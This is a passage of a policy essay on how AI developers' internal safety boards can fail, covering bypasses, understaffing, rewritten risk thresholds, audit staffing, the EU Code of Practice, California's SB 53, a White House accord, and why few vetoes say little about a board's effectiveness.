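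Schuett and colleagues warn that managers' reports to the board may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative, so a board should compare several sources. They also warn that a company can bury an important fact in a long document.

### Too little staff or time

A board with good information still needs people who can understand it. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have no known staff to do this, and the clean air committee was short of expertise after EPA disbanded its specialist panel.

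Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year. Its members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and an outside group, the Policing Project, did research and drafted reports for them. That arrangement might suit a board that comments on general policy, but members would not have enough time to review the evidence for a major model. Full-time members would learn more about the company, though Schuett and colleagues expect few qualified people to take the job.

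Internal audit can supply some of the missing labour. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff it.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employees do the audits | They know the company and can see its most sensitive material securely | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Employees and outside specialists share the work | Specialists add skills and credibility, while employees keep control of secrets | The two groups must agree who is responsible for what |
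| An outside firm does the audits | The company can start quickly and gains an outside view | The firm knows less about the company and needs access to its secrets |

They favour sharing the work under a chief auditor employed by the company, and cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. A company can start internal audits before it has a full team. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. AI developers would have more trouble recruiting, because few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing.

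Audits may also be too infrequent. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 110 days between major AI releases. They recommend more frequent audits after serious incidents or for the highest-risk areas. They consider annual audits suitable for governance, because decision rights and oversight structures rarely change. This looked reasonable in 2025 but less so in 2026, when Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in six months, Google moved its responsibility team to another division, and OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team. An annual audit would have caught some of these changes only well after they had affected a release.

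### Rules rewritten or left out of date

A company can also weaken a safety board by changing the rules the board applies, even if its membership stays the same. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times, and Google no longer names the councils that approve its safety plans. OpenAI, by contrast, had no finished standard for a Critical model in its framework when it needed one for GPT-6 Astra.

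Some changes are improvements, since an early threshold may measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need a public record of each change, with reasons, to tell improvements from retreats. They also recommend that developers specify in advance how much risk they will accept. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on this, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

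A developer might promise, to use invented numbers, to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people below one in ten thousand. If the company later raised that limit to one in a thousand, anyone could see the change. But nobody can estimate the chance of such an accident with much confidence, so a company might meet its target by adopting a more optimistic estimate, which is harder to notice than a change in the rule.

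Several developers also measure their risks against those of their competitors. If they all do so, each can relax its standards by pointing to the others. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk, which requires its board and trust to consent, is one check on this.

When companies loosen a rule, they could also keep applying the old version to any model that already exists. Executives would then have less to gain from changing a threshold just as a model approached it, and could still correct the rule for later models. An exception for obvious mistakes would need approval from someone who does not report to the chief executive.

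OpenAI has done part of this. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it shows the Safety and Security Committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary any material changes to the framework, which it assesses at least once a year. But the framework does not require the committee to approve those changes. A yearly assessment is also slow for a company that moved Astra from a possible Critical rating to public release in four weeks.

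### What the law and the White House accord require

Governments have begun to regulate how developers organize their safety work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one optional way to comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them.

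Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must create, implement and update a safety framework. Under Commitment 8 they must also make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works, and report the results to the board of directors or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that companies may choose who does the checking and how. The Code also covers resources and risk culture, and METR (2025) gave each its own section in a sample framework based on the Code.

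California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models that only their own staff use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, and it gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to break. The law also requires an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on serious risks, with reports going to officers and directors at least every quarter.

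OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The accord did not include dates, but the companies have since agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
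- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

| Failure | EU Code | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Whoever checks the company's processes might find it | A possible fine, if the company's framework required the review | The auditor might find it |
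| Override without public reasons | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Control of appointments | Not addressed | Not addressed | Touched on, through an independent board committee |
| Lost information | Results of checks go to the board | Anonymous reports go to officers and directors | A board committee reviews compliance |
| Too little staff or time | Requires adequate resources | Not addressed | Adds an internal team and an outside auditor |
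| Rules rewritten or out of date | Requires updates | Requires companies to publish and justify material changes | Sets a date for minimum standards |

None of the three would require chief executives to tell the public when they overrule a safety board, or prevent them from choosing the members of an internal board such as the Safety Advisory Group. The accord's independent committee could help at the level above the internal board, depending on what "independent" means. It could be a bigger change for Alphabet than for OpenAI, because Alphabet has published no equivalent of OpenAI's committee.

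SB 53 does less to prevent bypasses than one would expect from the size of its fine. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so skipping the group might not break the company's rules.

The outside auditors could be the most useful part of the accord, but each company hires its own, and Stan points out that they have no deadline. They might uncover several of these failures if they could compare releases with reviews, read the board's recommendations and interview evaluators. Checking only whether a safety team exists would produce a favorable report every year.

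### Why few vetoes prove little

How often a safety board stops releases can be a poor measure of its effectiveness over a small number of reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of proposed releases are unsafe and that a board catches half of them and never delays a safe one. It will delay 2.5 percent of the releases it reviews, on average. The chance that it delays none in 20 reviews is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent, compared with 100 percent for a board that approves everything.

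| Invented case | Chance of no delay in 20 reviews |
|---|---|
| The board approves everything | 100% |
| 1% of proposals are unsafe and the board catches half | 90% |
| 5% are unsafe and the board catches half | 60% |
| 5% are unsafe and the board catches all of them | 36% |

Twenty approvals in a row are weak evidence that a board is a rubber stamp. If 5 percent of releases have a problem that warrants delay, a board that catches half of those problems still has about a 60 percent chance of approving 20 releases in a row. Someone who at first thought this board and a rubber stamp equally likely should, after 20 approvals, put the chance of a rubber stamp at about 62 percent (1 ÷ 1.6). The better board's chance of never delaying a release falls below 5 percent only after 119 reviews, which would take about 36 years at one release every 110 days.

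A good board may also veto few proposals because executives expect hard questions and so hold back their riskiest ones. In the table, reducing the share of unsafe proposals from 5 to 1 percent raises the chance of a record with no vetoes from 60 to 90 percent, so a board that deters bad proposals looks more like a rubber stamp. Frequent vetoes can also mislead, because a board that often delays safe models would look vigilant without being accurate.

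Even a single real delay is informative, because a board that approves everything would never cause one. The two delays that Zico Kolter described under oath show that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not approve everything, but they don't show how many unsafe releases it missed.

A company could find out more by testing its board. Stelling and colleagues credit Nvidia with promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. A developer could similarly give its board an occasional file with a known flaw, such as a missing test, and record whether anyone notices. The directors or auditors would have to run the exercise, because executives could make the flaws easy to find.

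### The case against stronger boards

Additional review takes time. Schuett thinks internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in how OpenAI assessed GPT-4, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months to the six months the company had already spent on safety work. He argues that a delay may also benefit the developer. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023, Alphabet's share price fell 9 percent, wiping out about $100 billion in market value. This shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that a safety board would have caught the mistakes.

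Requiring a board to approve urgent repairs can also reduce safety by delaying them. A company could let security fixes go ahead at once and have the board review them afterwards. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding too large a majority can leave a board unable to act. For ordinary releases, a deadlock blocks any release that needs the board's approval but allows any that can go ahead unless the board objects.

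Stronger boards may also blur responsibility. Schuett quotes critics of the three-line scheme, who complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". An executive could defend a harmful release by pointing to the board's approval, and evaluators might be less careful if they expected the board to catch their mistakes. A company can reduce this danger by making the board's approval necessary but not sufficient. The chief executive would still have to decide to release the model and accept the remaining risk by name, as OpenAI's framework already requires of its chief executive or a delegate.

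The most serious objection to giving these boards a veto is that it could make staff less candid, and missing information is already one of the boards' main weaknesses. Staff may tell an adviser about a tentative worry but keep it from someone who could cancel two years of their work. Schuett expects some staff to oppose auditors who might find flaws in their work, especially if they can be held personally liable. The clean air committee's success with closure letters suggests that an adviser can learn a lot without a veto.

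A veto can also make people share more, because the board can withhold approval until it sees a missing test. This helps the board get evidence it knows to ask for, but does little to bring out a worry that only one engineer has.

Developers could give the job of collecting information to auditors who cannot block a launch, and leave the launch decision to a small committee of directors. This would help only partly, because staff would soon realize that what they told the auditors might reach the committee. METR's review of Claude Opus 4 suggests that a company can be open with reviewers who have no veto, but no launch depended on that review.
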